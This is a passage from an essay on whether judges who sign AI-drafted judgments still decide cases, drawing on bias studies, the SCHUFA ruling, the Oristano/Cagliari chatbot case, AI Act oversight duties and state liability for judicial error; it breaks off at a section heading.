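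The report of Lord Sales's speech, with its suggestions about consent and a first decision by machine, appeared about six weeks later. He and Vos are clearly more open to robot judges than Birss was in his statement. But the statement governs the tools that courts adopt now, while Vos and Sales were describing what the law might later allow. A judge could hold both views, and Vos nearly does. Sales added the condition that some lawyers and judges may have to train without AI, because a right to a human judge would be worth little if nobody had the skill to check the machine.

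Others are more sceptical. Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, told a parliamentary committee that AI would do "the laundry so that judges can do the art", as Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reports. Lord Reed, the president of the Supreme Court, thinks AI could threaten public trust as much as populism does, according to Botsford's *Supreme Court president raises alarm over AI deciding legal cases* (2026). The retired justice Lord Sumption completely rejects replacing human judges with AI in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

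Briggs thinks the people, and especially taxpayers, should settle whether machines may decide some cases. He calls this a "democratic question", not one for judges. This seems right, since judges have an obvious interest in whether machines replace them. But a majority of taxpayers may be happy with a cheap court that they never expect to use.

### Whether people find a machine's decision fair

Researchers can partly test Lord Reed's worry about trust. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia did so in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), with two experiments on members of the American public. Participants read about a legal proceeding, such as a consumer's claim for a refund or a decision on bail, and rated its fairness. The researchers varied whether the judge was human or AI, whether the party got a hearing, and whether people could understand the decision.

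Participants rated the human judge as fairer than the AI judge, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap. A hearing and an understandable decision each raised the AI judge's ratings. An AI judge that offered both was rated about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. This is useful for designing machine courts, but it does not mean that the gap disappears when human judges also offer both.

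The gap arose mainly because participants doubted that the AI would reach an accurate result and consider the case thoroughly. They worried less about whether it would let the party speak or understand her point of view. If this explanation is right, the gap could shrink as people learn that machines decide well. It would also mean that the public cares less than Greco or Paar about what a machine is.

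A team in Rotterdam led by Gizem Yalcin (2023) ran two experiments with 1,822 participants. People recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide their case. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when a case was emotionally complex, while technical complexity did not have the same effect. This supports starting with algorithmic decisions on flight-delay claims and leaving custody disputes to human judges.

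How fair people consider an algorithm also depends on the stage of a court's work at which it is used. Dovilė Barysė and Roee Sarel (2024) found that people considered algorithms fairest for gathering information. Yoan Hermstrüwer and Pascal Langenbach (2023) tested government decisions on policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants gave the highest fairness scores to decisions in which a human used a machine's prediction and stayed closely involved, and the lowest to fully automatic ones. These were not court cases, but the result suggests that many people want both a machine and a human involved.

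Natali Helberger, Theo Araujo and Claes de Vreese (2020) asked 958 people in the Netherlands whether a human or a computer would decide more fairly, and more chose the computer. The question was about decisions in general, and people may answer differently when they picture a judge. In an American study of bail and sentencing by Anna Fine and colleagues (2025), participants saw judges who relied on their own expertise as more legitimate than judges who relied on AI. Vos believes that younger people do not share their elders' hostility to machine decisions, but he cites no survey to support this.

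Almost everyone in these experiments was reading about somebody else's case. They had not lost €250 under the procedure they were judging, let alone a year of their lives, and people who lose tend to judge a procedure more harshly than people who win. Courts could learn more from a pilot in which real passengers choose between an immediate decision by a machine and a later one by a judge. Researchers would then ask the losers whether the procedure was fair and count how many now want a human judge instead. They would also have to check whether the decisions were right, because a program could make people feel heard by asking polite questions, yet ignore their answers when deciding the case.

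## Whether the judge who signs a machine's draft still decides

Most European rules let software help prepare a judgment as long as a judge adopts it as her own. This is close to the mix of human and machine that people rated fairest in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's experiments. Suppose a program at the local court in Erding gives the judge a finished draft dismissing our passenger's claim. The draft states that the storm was extreme and cites a weather report. She may change every word before signing. But her signature looks the same whether she spent an hour on the file or ten seconds, so it doesn't show who decided that the storm was extreme.

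### How a draft influences its reader

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first figure or proposal one sees, even when it deserves no weight. This is how the loaded dice shifted German lawyers' sentences. Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich (2001) found the same effect when they asked American federal magistrate judges to set damages for a man who had lost the use of his legs. Some judges first had to rule on a plainly hopeless motion claiming that the case was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. These judges awarded $882,000 on average, compared with $1,249,000 among judges who had not seen the motion.

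A draft judgment proposes an outcome and gives reasons for it. Compensation in a flight claim is fixed, so the risk is that the judge will too readily accept the draft's finding on whether a storm excuses the airline from paying. In a diesel emissions case, damages range from 5 to 15 per cent of the car's price, and a draft that awards 10 per cent may lead the judge to stay close to that figure.

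A judge who starts with the draft may also read the file selectively. She might check that the weather report supports the draft, then skim a witness statement the draft doesn't mention. The German criminal lawyer Bernd Schünemann observed a similar effect in experiments that involved no machine. Judges who had read the investigation file before a simulated trial convicted much more often than judges who had not, and took in less of the evidence that favoured the defendant.

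Automation bias adds to this when the proposal comes from a machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) asked students to monitor a simulated flight. Students with an automated aid missed about 40 per cent of the events that the aid failed to report, while students who had to watch the instruments themselves missed about 3 per cent. A judge could similarly miss a fact that the draft omits, which is harder to notice than a false statement because the page contains nothing for her to check.

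Experience only partly protects people from following a machine's wrong suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists in Germany classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists were right 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Radiologists aren't judges, but these were working in their own field and had good reason to trust their own judgment.

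Quattrociocchi (2026), in a journal for Italian magistrates, describes a "delegating temptation" that comes with the polished prose of language models. Fluent language, a coherent argument and a confident tone lead readers to accept a text early and to mistake a well-written answer for a well-founded one. When a trainee's draft is clumsy, the judge knows to be careful, but a language model describes a storm equally well whether or not it happened.

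A heavy workload leaves a judge less time to question a draft. If she has six hours for 40 drafts, she can give each one nine minutes. Better software may help less than expected, because the share of wrong judgments depends on both how often the drafts are wrong and how often the judge misses the error. Suppose 10 per cent of drafts are wrong and she catches 80 per cent of the errors. Then 2 per cent of her judgments are wrong. If a better program gets only 5 per cent of drafts wrong, but she has learned to trust it and catches only half of the errors, 2.5 per cent of her judgments are wrong.

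These figures are invented, but people do get worse at spotting errors as errors become rarer. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Over the years a judge may also lose the skill she needs to check a draft. The best recent evidence again comes from medicine. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to detect precancerous growths. In examinations without the AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. Nobody has measured how quickly a judge who stops writing reasons might lose her skill.

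Judges copied texts without checking them even before AI could write them. NT+ Diritto's *Copia-incolla in sentenza* describes a 2025 judgment from Patti in Sicily about a consumer loan. According to the losing party, the judge copied whole passages from an article on a legal website, including mistakes such as a reference to a Venice appeal ruling that has a different date and concerns something else. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *Sentenze scritte con l'aiuto dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reports that the appeal court in Messina refused to suspend the judgment because the criticisms needed a full examination. NT+ Diritto concludes that automation bias is an old habit of relying on authority, now applied to a new source. That is partly true, but a judge has to look for a web article, while a drafting program can put a text written for the case in every file.

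### Judges who saw a machine's recommendation

The experiments and field studies with real judges, which come mostly from the United States and concern risk scores rather than drafts, give less cause for alarm. In about 1,900 first arrests in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly varied whether the judge received a computed risk assessment before deciding on bail. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2025) found that the assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, and that the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that the assessment had little effect on the judge's decisions, which suggests that the judge did not follow it blindly.

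Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied risk scores in Virginia's criminal courts. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but they also departed systematically from the recommendations, for instance by treating young defendants more leniently than their scores suggested. In an experiment by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020), 340 American judges sentenced a fictional offender. Seeing the same risk assessment made them more likely to imprison him if he was relatively poor and less likely if he was better off.

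These judges used the scores selectively instead of obeying them, which is not obviously better for the defendant. A judge who cites a score only when it supports her view can use it to justify her decision, but it does not help her catch her mistakes.

A European study found similar evidence about officials' obedience. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. This is evidence against a special deference to machines, but it is less reassuring about drafts, since people may defer to machines and human experts alike.

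Warnings seem to help very little. Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the warnings that the Supreme Court of Wisconsin requires when judges receive risk scores. The 878 participants, laypeople with jury experience, decided on bail in 50 past cases. The warnings changed their risk estimates and their confidence, but not whether they granted bail.

In the experiment closest to legal drafting, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) gave 127 American law students six legal tasks to complete with a reasoning model, an AI legal research tool, or no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and students worked faster on most tasks. The reasoning model also led to some invented sources, while students who used the research tool produced about as many invented sources as those without AI. A ban on machine drafts would therefore make the work somewhat worse as well as slower.

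This evidence doesn't show how often European judges would correct a wrong draft, because a judge given a risk score still writes her own reasons and a student's memo binds nobody. An experiment could test this by giving European judges complete files, giving half the judges drafts with planted mistakes as well, and counting how many of the mistakes remain in their decisions. Nobody seems to have published one. The concern about drafts therefore rests on a plausible mechanism that researchers have measured mostly in other professions.

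### Whether forbidding replacement makes assistance safe

Some legal scholars think the mechanism is strong enough to overturn the usual view that using AI to assist judges must be safer than using it to replace them. They suspect that human oversight appeals to lawmakers for the same reason that the middle of three products appeals to shoppers. A judge with an AI assistant seems to combine the best of both extremes, because a court without AI looks backward and one without humans looks reckless.

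They object that the judge's strengths do not simply make up for the machine's weaknesses. Courts most want machines for tasks that people do badly, but people are least able to notice a machine's mistakes in those tasks. For instance, judges are poor at telling whether a witness is lying, so they could not check the results of software that claims to detect lies.

If the judge merely rubber-stamps the draft, the decision has passed to the machine without anyone having authorised it. On this argument, hidden delegation is worse than open delegation, because a parliament that openly let a program decide flight claims would have to pass a law and would presumably demand strict tests. A drafting assistant may escape such tests because everyone assumes that the judge will catch its errors. Greco gives the same warning with the image of a Trojan horse, but these scholars also propose assigning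 each task entirely to either the judge or the program. A program that has proved reliable can take over tasks such as transcription, anonymisation or filling in addresses. Where the judge's and the program's contributions are hard to separate, as in drafting reasons, lawmakers should decide openly which of them does the task, even if this means banning AI from it.

The claim that hidden delegation to a machine is worse than open delegation depends on AI assistants being tested less strictly than AI judges. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems will partly prevent this, though some assistants may avoid those duties through the exemption for preparatory tasks.

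It is also hard to separate clerical work from judging. Il Riformista's *Anche i magistrati scrivono le sentenze con l'IA* reports that Italy's Court of Cassation has tested an agent based on Copilot in its tax section. The agent reads incoming appeals and fills in the form the court uses to screen them, and the court is considering extending the trial to its civil sections. A judge who starts from the completed form may never notice a ground of appeal that it leaves out.

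Ben Green (2022), an American scholar of public policy, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He would make an agency justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to public review. A court that wanted Stuttgart's pre-filled rejections, for example, would first have to show that judges notice when the figures are wrong.

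### Article 14 and the judge as overseer

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. This last requirement is modest, because a judge can be aware of the bias and still miss the witness who saw other planes landing.

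Under Article 26, the institution that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might appoint the judge who receives the drafts, since she already reads each one and nobody else may tell her how to decide. The article *Judges-in-the-loop* examines the responsibilities, skills, motivations and biases of judges in this role. It concludes that the task is too big for them alone and proposes another way to involve judges in oversight.

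There are good reasons to agree. The Erding judge sees one file at a time, but if the program misreads arrival times from one airport, or treats passengers' witnesses as less reliable than airlines' records, the error appears only when someone compares hundreds of cases. She has no time set aside to study the system. She would also have to check whether she relies on it too much, and people are bad at judging that about themselves.

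The Act goes further for remote biometric identification systems, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. It does not require a second person to check court drafts, and adding one for every flight claim would use up the time that the software saves. A court could instead leave each case to its judge and have a small group of judges and technicians review the system as a whole, without deciding the cases they examine. That group could find the faulty airport without telling any judge how to rule.

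### The SCHUFA test

Article 22 of the GDPR would protect hardly anyone if any signature were enough to stop a judgment from being based "solely" on automated processing. European data-protection authorities therefore require more than token human involvement, from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. A judge always has both, so what matters is whether she uses them before signing a machine's draft.

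The Court of Justice considered a similar problem in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it explained the method only in general terms and kept the weighting of the factors secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

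The Court rejected this division. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court also reasoned that treating only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would owe the woman no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

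By analogy, the draft in our passenger's case would be the automated decision if Erding's judges drew strongly on such drafts. The analogy is imperfect because a score passes from one company to another, while a draft may stay inside the court, which can be asked to explain both the software and the judgment. The Court also did not address texts that a professional must examine and justify in her own name. But its concern about evasion still has some force, because a court could otherwise avoid Article 22 by adding a judge's signature that has no effect on the outcome.

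Under the ruling, not all influence is decisive. If judges often reject the drafts, or reach their own view first, the drafts do not play the role that the score did. But a judge who reads a good draft and agrees with it behaves much like one who signs it unread, so a high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show that a judge draws strongly on the drafts.

German constitutional lawyers face a similar question. A project at the University of Münster starts from the view that AI recommendations that largely shape a decision and are hard to understand endanger the courts' monopoly on deciding. It uses forecasts about offenders, which German courts need for suspended sentences and early release, to work out how transparent a recommendation must be for the judge to remain autonomous. *SCHUFA* leaves out this question of transparency. A judge may give a recommendation great weight and still decide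 for herself if she can see what it is based on and would give it the same weight after checking.

### The chatbot's sentence in the Oristano judgment

The question went to court in Italy after a chatbot's reply appeared in a judgment. A company that had lost a civil case in Oristano, in Sardinia, found the reply in the middle of the written reasons. It began, "Perfect. I'll build you the reasoning paragraph in the style of a judgment", followed by a promise that the paragraph would be technically solid and fit the approach the user wanted to take. The judge had evidently copied the chatbot's answer, including its opening line, into the judgment. According to Libero's *Giudice scagionato*, the company's lawyers appealed at once.

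In July 2026 the court of appeal in Cagliari rejected the challenge. According to L'Unione Sarda's *L'AI indossa la toga*, the three judges, led by Maria Teresa Spano, accepted that the sentence came from a machine but held that this did not prove the judge had delegated interpreting the law or assessing the evidence. In the passage quoted by La Verità, the court treats the use of generative AI in drafting as evident, but distinguishes it from the interpreting, evaluating and deciding that Article 15 of Law 132/2025 reserves to the judge.

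Press accounts disagree about who wrote the judgment. L'Unione Sarda and Libero attribute it to the Tribunale of Oristano, an ordinary court of first instance. TVN24's *Skorzystał ze sztucznej inteligencji*, a Polish report based on the Roman daily *Il Messaggero*, attributes it to a justice of the peace, who handles minor civil cases. The Tribunale is much more likely, because in Italy appeals from a justice of the peace go to the Tribunale, and only appeals from the Tribunale go to a court of appeal. The confusion may have arisen because honorary judges who help out in the tribunals also have "of the peace" in their title.

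It is also unclear what kind of ruling the Cagliari court gave. Dire's *Giustizia, 'assolto' l'uso dell'IA in una sentenza* calls it an order, while L'Unione Sarda describes it as confirming the judgment. Italian appeal courts use orders for decisions such as whether to suspend a judgment until they have heard the appeal, as in the Patti case. A party cannot appeal that kind of order. TVN24 reports that the company has gone to the Court of Cassation, which suggests that the Cagliari ruling ended the appeal. The company's lawyers intend to argue there that the judge made a gross error by pasting part of his dialogue with the algorithm into the judgment.

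The wording of the chatbot's reply gives Cagliari some support, because if the program offered to follow "the approach you want to adopt", the user had probably already given it one. A commentary quoted by La Verità likewise distinguishes asking a system to express a conclusion more clearly from asking it who is right. In 2015 the joint chambers of the Court of Cassation held that a judgment is not void merely because its reasons copy one party's brief, as long as the reasons are clear and attributable to the court. If a judge may adopt the winner's arguments word for word, the use of a paragraph from a chatbot is not an obvious reason to annul a judgment.

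But a losing party can hardly ever prove delegation. The company has the judgment and one stray sentence, while the prompts and earlier answers are in the judge's account. Under the appeal court's test, the losing party must prove what happened in the judge's mind without access to that evidence. Delegation would be even harder to prove against a more careful judge who delegated everything and deleted the first line.

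Lawyers' organisations complained mainly of unequal treatment. Giampaolo Di Marco, secretary general of the lawyers' association Anf, told Dire that the ruling was blatantly contradictory, because judges had ordered lawyers to pay for using AI in similar situations. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because the sanctioned lawyer in La Verità's example, from Syracuse, had cited invented Cassation rulings, and nobody has reported an invented ruling in the Oristano judgment. Il Fatto Quotidiano's *E se le future sentenze le scrivesse l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026) describes a closer parallel. In April 2026 a court in Rovigo found that a lawyer's papers contained a chatbot's offer to continue drafting. In the passage quoted, the court said that using such tools was not forbidden and called for more careful checking, which is about as lenient as Cagliari was.

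Matteo Pinna, who chairs the Cagliari bar, has a better objection. He told L'Unione Sarda that a judge shows in her written reasons that she has understood the case, and that if she delegates them she will not notice when the reasoning fails. His objection applies even to a judge who chose the outcome herself, as Frauke's users apparently do. A chatbot will produce an argument for almost any result, so she loses the warning she would get when an opinion "won't write".

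Francesco Petrelli, who heads the national association of criminal lawyers, argues in Libero that opaque algorithms conflict with the duty to give reasons, because a judge must control the criteria by which she assesses a case. In L'Unione Sarda, Leonardo Filippi, a former professor of criminal procedure, says he would keep AI out of the courts entirely. Giovanni Manca, who teaches criminal law in Cagliari, tells the same paper he thinks the court was right and the judge's use of AI was lawful.

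Cagliari's test also does not cover whether the judge checked the text. In February 2026, a tax court in Palermo filed a judgment that still contained a chatbot's note about having removed repetitions and tidied the text for insertion. The machine had apparently only edited the text, a smaller intervention than in Oristano. Domani's *A Palermo arriva il primo caso italiano di un giudice che scrive* argues that the failure to reread is what matters, because someone who misses something so obvious may have missed anything else. A judge can make every decision herself, as Article 15 requires, and still sign a text that does not match what she decided.

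### The two tests side by side

| | *SCHUFA* | Cagliari |
|---|---|---|
| Machine output | A credit score | A paragraph of reasons |
| Legal rule | Article 22 GDPR | Article 15 of Law 132/2025 |
| Question | Does the recipient draw strongly on the output? | Did the judge delegate the interpretation, assessment or decision? |
| Evidence considered | A low score led to refusal in almost all cases | One judgment and a chatbot's reply left in it |
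| Whom the rule protects | Natural persons | Any party |
| If the answer is yes | The output counts as an automated decision, which needs a legal basis and safeguards | The judgment breaches the rule and could presumably fall on appeal |

The two rulings apply different rules to different facts, so they do not contradict each other. The losing party in Oristano could not have relied on Article 22 because it was a company. But under Cagliari's test, our passenger has to show that the judge in her case let the program decide it, while under *SCHUFA* she could point to the court's practice, for example that its judges had signed 990 of the last 1,000 drafts unchanged.

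*SCHUFA* is the better starting point because overreliance is a habit that shows up across many cases. But a pattern is weak evidence about an individual judge, who may have studied this one file with great care. A sensible combination would shift the burden of proof when a court's judges almost always follow the drafts, so that the court has to show what its judge did in the case at hand. Neither ruling contains this rule. The Court of Cassation could move Italian law in that direction if it reaches the issue, since who has to prove delegation is a question of law.

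### Safeguards

The most promising safeguard is for the judge to record her own view before she sees the draft. She reads the file, writes two lines ("claim succeeds; ordinary summer storm, other flights landed"), and then opens the program's text. If the two differ, she has to think about why. Spain lets a system draft only when the user wants it, which allows this sequence but does not require it.

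Experiments give the idea qualified support. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making laypeople think before accepting AI advice, including asking for their own answer first. Taken together, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, although participants liked them less. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tried the same order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. A judge who commits herself early may therefore anchor on her own mistake. She also has to read the whole file, which removes much of the time saved. For disputed facts the extra reading is worthwhile, because otherwise nobody would have read the file.

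Disclosure to the parties is less burdensome. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, Article 26 will require courts to tell people when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. Article 86 will give people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role. Italian professionals must already tell their clients about their use of AI, as Il Riformista notes, and Pinna wants the same transparency from judges and lawyers. A notice saying only that "the court used AI" would help our passenger very little, because she needs to know whether the program transcribed the hearing or proposed that she should lose. Disclosure may also provoke appeals from people who would have lost anyway, and it does not make the judge read more carefully.

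Logs would have settled most of the argument about Oristano. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and institutions must keep the logs they control for at least six months, which may be too short for an appeal. A useful log would show when the judge recorded her view, when she opened the draft and what she changed, without including everything she typed. In Germany the secrecy of deliberation protects what judges say to each other before a decision, and prompts can resemble such conversations, so the full record could stay sealed unless an appeal court had a concrete reason to open it. The judiciary should hold the logs itself, because a ministry might use the timestamps to measure how fast judges work.

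A log of approvals does not prove that a judge read the drafts, because people can click without reading, even when approval is "blocking", as the CSM requires. The share of drafts that a judge changes is also ambiguous, since a low share may mean good drafts or inattentive judges.

To test whether judges who sign a machine's drafts still decide the cases, a court could select 200 signed drafts at random and have other judges decide the same cases without seeing the drafts. Because two judges disagree fairly often even without a machine, the court would also do this with 200 judgments written without drafts, for comparison. If the second judge disagrees in 30 of the first group and 28 of the second, the drafts have probably not done much harm, but 60 and 28 would mean something is wrong. The original judgments would stand unless a party appealed, which protects judicial independence but may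 leave a known mistake in place.

A court could also plant errors in the drafts. Airport security services insert images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. Similarly, judges who had agreed to take part could occasionally receive a draft with an error, such as a wrong arrival time, and the system would stop that draft before it reached the parties. Judges may find this demeaning, but it is the most direct way to measure how many errors they catch, which determines whether a better program produces better judgments.

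All these safeguards depend on judges being free to refuse the software's help. An expert interviewed by Plattform Lernende Systeme, a German AI network, and the presidents of the Oberlandesgerichte both insist on this freedom, but judges with only nine minutes for each file would have little of it. Pinna wants courts to spend the time that software saves on critical checking rather than on more judgments. That use of the time is the least technical of the safeguards and probably the hardest to keep, because courts buy drafting software largely to get through more cases.

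## Who answers when a decision made with AI is wrong

Whatever safeguards a court adopts, some wrong drafts will become judgments. People who then demand accountability can mean different things. The losing party may want the court to correct or explain the decision. She may also want compensation for her losses, or a sanction for whoever was at fault, such as a reprimand, a fine or, in an extreme case, prison. A court can correct a mistake without punishing anyone, and a state can pay for a mistake that it never corrects, so there may be an accountability gap for one of these demands and not for the rest.

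### A miscounted deadline

Suppose our passenger landed late in Munich in July 2023 and sued for €250 in September 2026. The airline pleads that she sued too late. German law gives her three years from the end of the year in which her claim arose, so she has until 31 December 2026. The program instead counts three years from the day of the flight, which puts the deadline in July 2026, and produces a judgment dismissing the claim.

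This could happen in three ways. A judge may sign the program's draft without noticing the mistake. The program may issue the judgment itself, and a human judge reviews it if the passenger objects within 30 days. Or the program may issue a final judgment that no human can review.

### Whether anyone corrects it

If a judge signed the draft, the normal remedy is an appeal. But since January 2026, a party can appeal a German local court's decision only if more than €1,000 is at stake (€600 before that) or the local court itself gives permission because the case raises a question of wider importance, which one miscounted deadline does not. A family of five on the same flight, suing together for €1,250, could appeal and would almost certainly win. Our passenger, travelling alone, could only complain that the court had violated her right to be heard. That complaint goes back to the court that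 made the mistake, and it works if she had pointed out the correct rule and the court ignored her. Spain is stricter, with no appeal in ordinary money claims of up to €3,000.

She may therefore do better under a robot judge, because the safeguards that the GDPR requires would probably include a human hearing on request, whatever the amount of her claim. She would still have to object in time, and if she reads that her claim expired in July, she may well believe it and not object.

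If no human can review a judgment, a mistake in it stands unless the court reopens the case on its own initiative, as Latvian courts may do when an automated ruling contains an error.

### Whether anyone explains it

Losing parties learn why they lost mainly from the court's written reasons. Here the reasons would help, because any lawyer who read that the claim expired in July 2026 would see the mistake. But in small German cases, the court may leave the reasons out of the judgment if the parties agree or if it has put the main points in the hearing record. The reasons also don't show that a program counted the days.

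The AI Act adds a right to that information. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person subject to a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when a deployer, here the court, bases the decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

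A program that drafts whole judgments should count as high-risk, so the passenger could use Article 86 when a judge had signed its draft. She would have to wait until December 2027, when the rules on high-risk court systems start to apply. A separate tool that only calculates deadlines might fall under the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, and a calculator built on coded rules is outside the Act. Article 86 also allows exceptions in EU or national law, which a government could try to use to keep a judge's exchanges with her drafting program secret.

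Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. This limit matters most when a machine decides alone, because the GDPR already entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that this means explaining intelligibly the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. According to a commentary from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, Article 86 will probably have limited practical effect, partly because of its overlap with the GDPR right. That seems fair for robot judges. But when a judge signs a machine's draft, Article 86 may be the only way for the losing party to learn what the machine did, and learning it doesn't reopen the case.

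### Whether the state pays for a judge's mistake

Under Article 34 of Germany's Basic Law, which Durner (2022) explains for students in *Staatshaftungsrecht I*, the state is liable when an official breaches a duty owed to someone, and it can recover the money from the official only for intent or gross negligence. But section 839(2) of the civil code makes an exception, known as the judges' privilege. An official who breaches a duty in giving judgment is liable only if the breach is a crime. *Judicial Accountability and Public Liability* (2012), an article on the privilege, describes it as immunising judges from liability. Because the state takes over the judge's liability, the exception protects the state too, and the passenger gets no compensation for an honest miscount, however careless.

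Lawyers give two reasons for the privilege. Judges should be able to decide without worrying about being sued, and a dispute has to end, which it wouldn't if each loser could argue the case again in a claim for damages.

EU law sets a minimum for national law. In *Köbler, Case C-224/01* (2003), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the claim of a professor in Innsbruck who wanted a long-service pay supplement, for which Austria counted only years at Austrian universities. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court had asked the Court of Justice about the rule, then withdrawn the question and ruled against him, and he sued Austria for the money.

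Several governments argued that nobody could hold a state liable for the decision of a supreme court, because this would undermine final judgments and judicial independence. The Court replied that damages leave the old judgment standing, and that the state pays, not the judge. It set three conditions:

- the rule the court broke must be meant to give rights to individuals
- the breach must be sufficiently serious, which for a court of last instance means that it "manifestly infringed the applicable law"
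- the breach must have directly caused the loss

The court hearing the claim decides whether an infringement is manifest by considering how clear the rule was, whether the breach was intentional, whether the mistake was excusable, and whether the judges failed to refer a question to the Court of Justice when they should have. A decision that plainly contradicts the Court of Justice's case law always meets this test. The threshold is high, and Köbler himself lost. According to the headnote of *Gerhard Köbler v Republik Österreich*, the Austrian court had unintentionally misread an earlier judgment, on a question whose answer was not obvious.

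The passenger easily meets part of the test. If she can't appeal, the local court is the court of last instance, and the deadline rule is clear, so the mistake is hard to excuse. But *Köbler* concerns breaches of EU law, and although her claim comes from an EU regulation, the deadline for suing comes from the German civil code. She would have to argue that the court took away her European right by misapplying the German rule, and few people would pay a lawyer to argue that for €250.

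### Italy's law after two defeats in Luxembourg

Italy's Law 117/1988 let people claim damages from the state for harm a magistrate caused intentionally or through gross negligence. It excluded mistakes in interpreting the law or assessing facts and evidence, the tasks that make up most of a judge's work. In the *Traghetti del Mediterraneo* case, a ferry company said that Italy's highest court had misapplied EU competition law. The press release on the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Communities' *The Court confirms that a Member State is liable for damage caused* (2006), explains that national law may not set a stricter test than manifest infringement. Italy kept its statute, and the Court ruled against the country again in 2011, as Agence Europe reported in *Court finds against Italy on civil liability in EU law breaches* (2011).

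The law had helped almost no one. Dal Canto calls it wholly ineffective in *La legge n. 18/2015 sulla responsabilità civile dello Stato*. In guidelines quoted in Blitz Quotidiano's *Responsabilità civile dei magistrati*, the justice ministry conceded that the law's restrictions had in practice kept claimants out.

Italy's parliament changed the law on magistrates' civil liability in 2015. Claimants still sue the state rather than the magistrate, but the reform abolished a preliminary hearing that had filtered out claims, according to *La responsabilità civile dei magistrati*, a summary by the Democratic Party's deputies. It also widened the definition of gross negligence to include manifest breaches of the law and misreading the facts or the evidence. A court in Verona challenged the part about misreading before the Constitutional Court, but that part is still in force. Biondi, in *Sulla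 responsabilità civile dello Stato e dei magistrati*, particularly welcomes the separation of the state's liability from the magistrate's, which means the state can owe money for a mistake without being able to recover it from the magistrate. The state can recover money only if the magistrate acted intentionally or with inexcusable negligence, and for negligence it can take at most half a year's net salary.

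If an Italian judge signed a draft with a plainly wrong deadline, the passenger would have a decent claim, whether or not the deadline came from EU law. Spain goes further in principle. Article 121 of its Constitution entitles people to compensation from the state for judicial error and for the abnormal functioning of the justice system, without proof of fault. But for judicial error, the Supreme Court must normally declare the error first, and it does so only for glaring mistakes. A claimant could avoid this step by presenting a software fault as abnormal functioning.

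### Whether the state pays for a machine's mistake

No German court seems to have decided how these rules apply to a robot judge. The privilege protects an official who gives judgment, and no official gives judgment when a program decides the case. But officials chose the program, tested it and put it into service. If they never checked whether it could count time correctly to the end of a year, they may have been negligent in an ordinary administrative task, for which the state has no special protection. The passenger could then have a better claim against the state for a program's error than for a judge's.

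A court might avoid this result by extending the privilege, since disputes decided by a machine also need to end. The privilege's other justification, protecting judges from the fear of being sued, is much weaker because a program has no such fear. The passenger would also lose her claim if she had carelessly failed to object to the program's ruling, because German law denies damages to anyone who neglects an available remedy.

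*Köbler* would probably still apply, since the Court treated the state as a single entity, whichever of its organs had broken the law. But some of its factors are hard to apply to a program. It makes little sense to ask whether a program intended the infringement, or whether its mistake was excusable because it usually counts correctly.

### Why the supplier rarely pays

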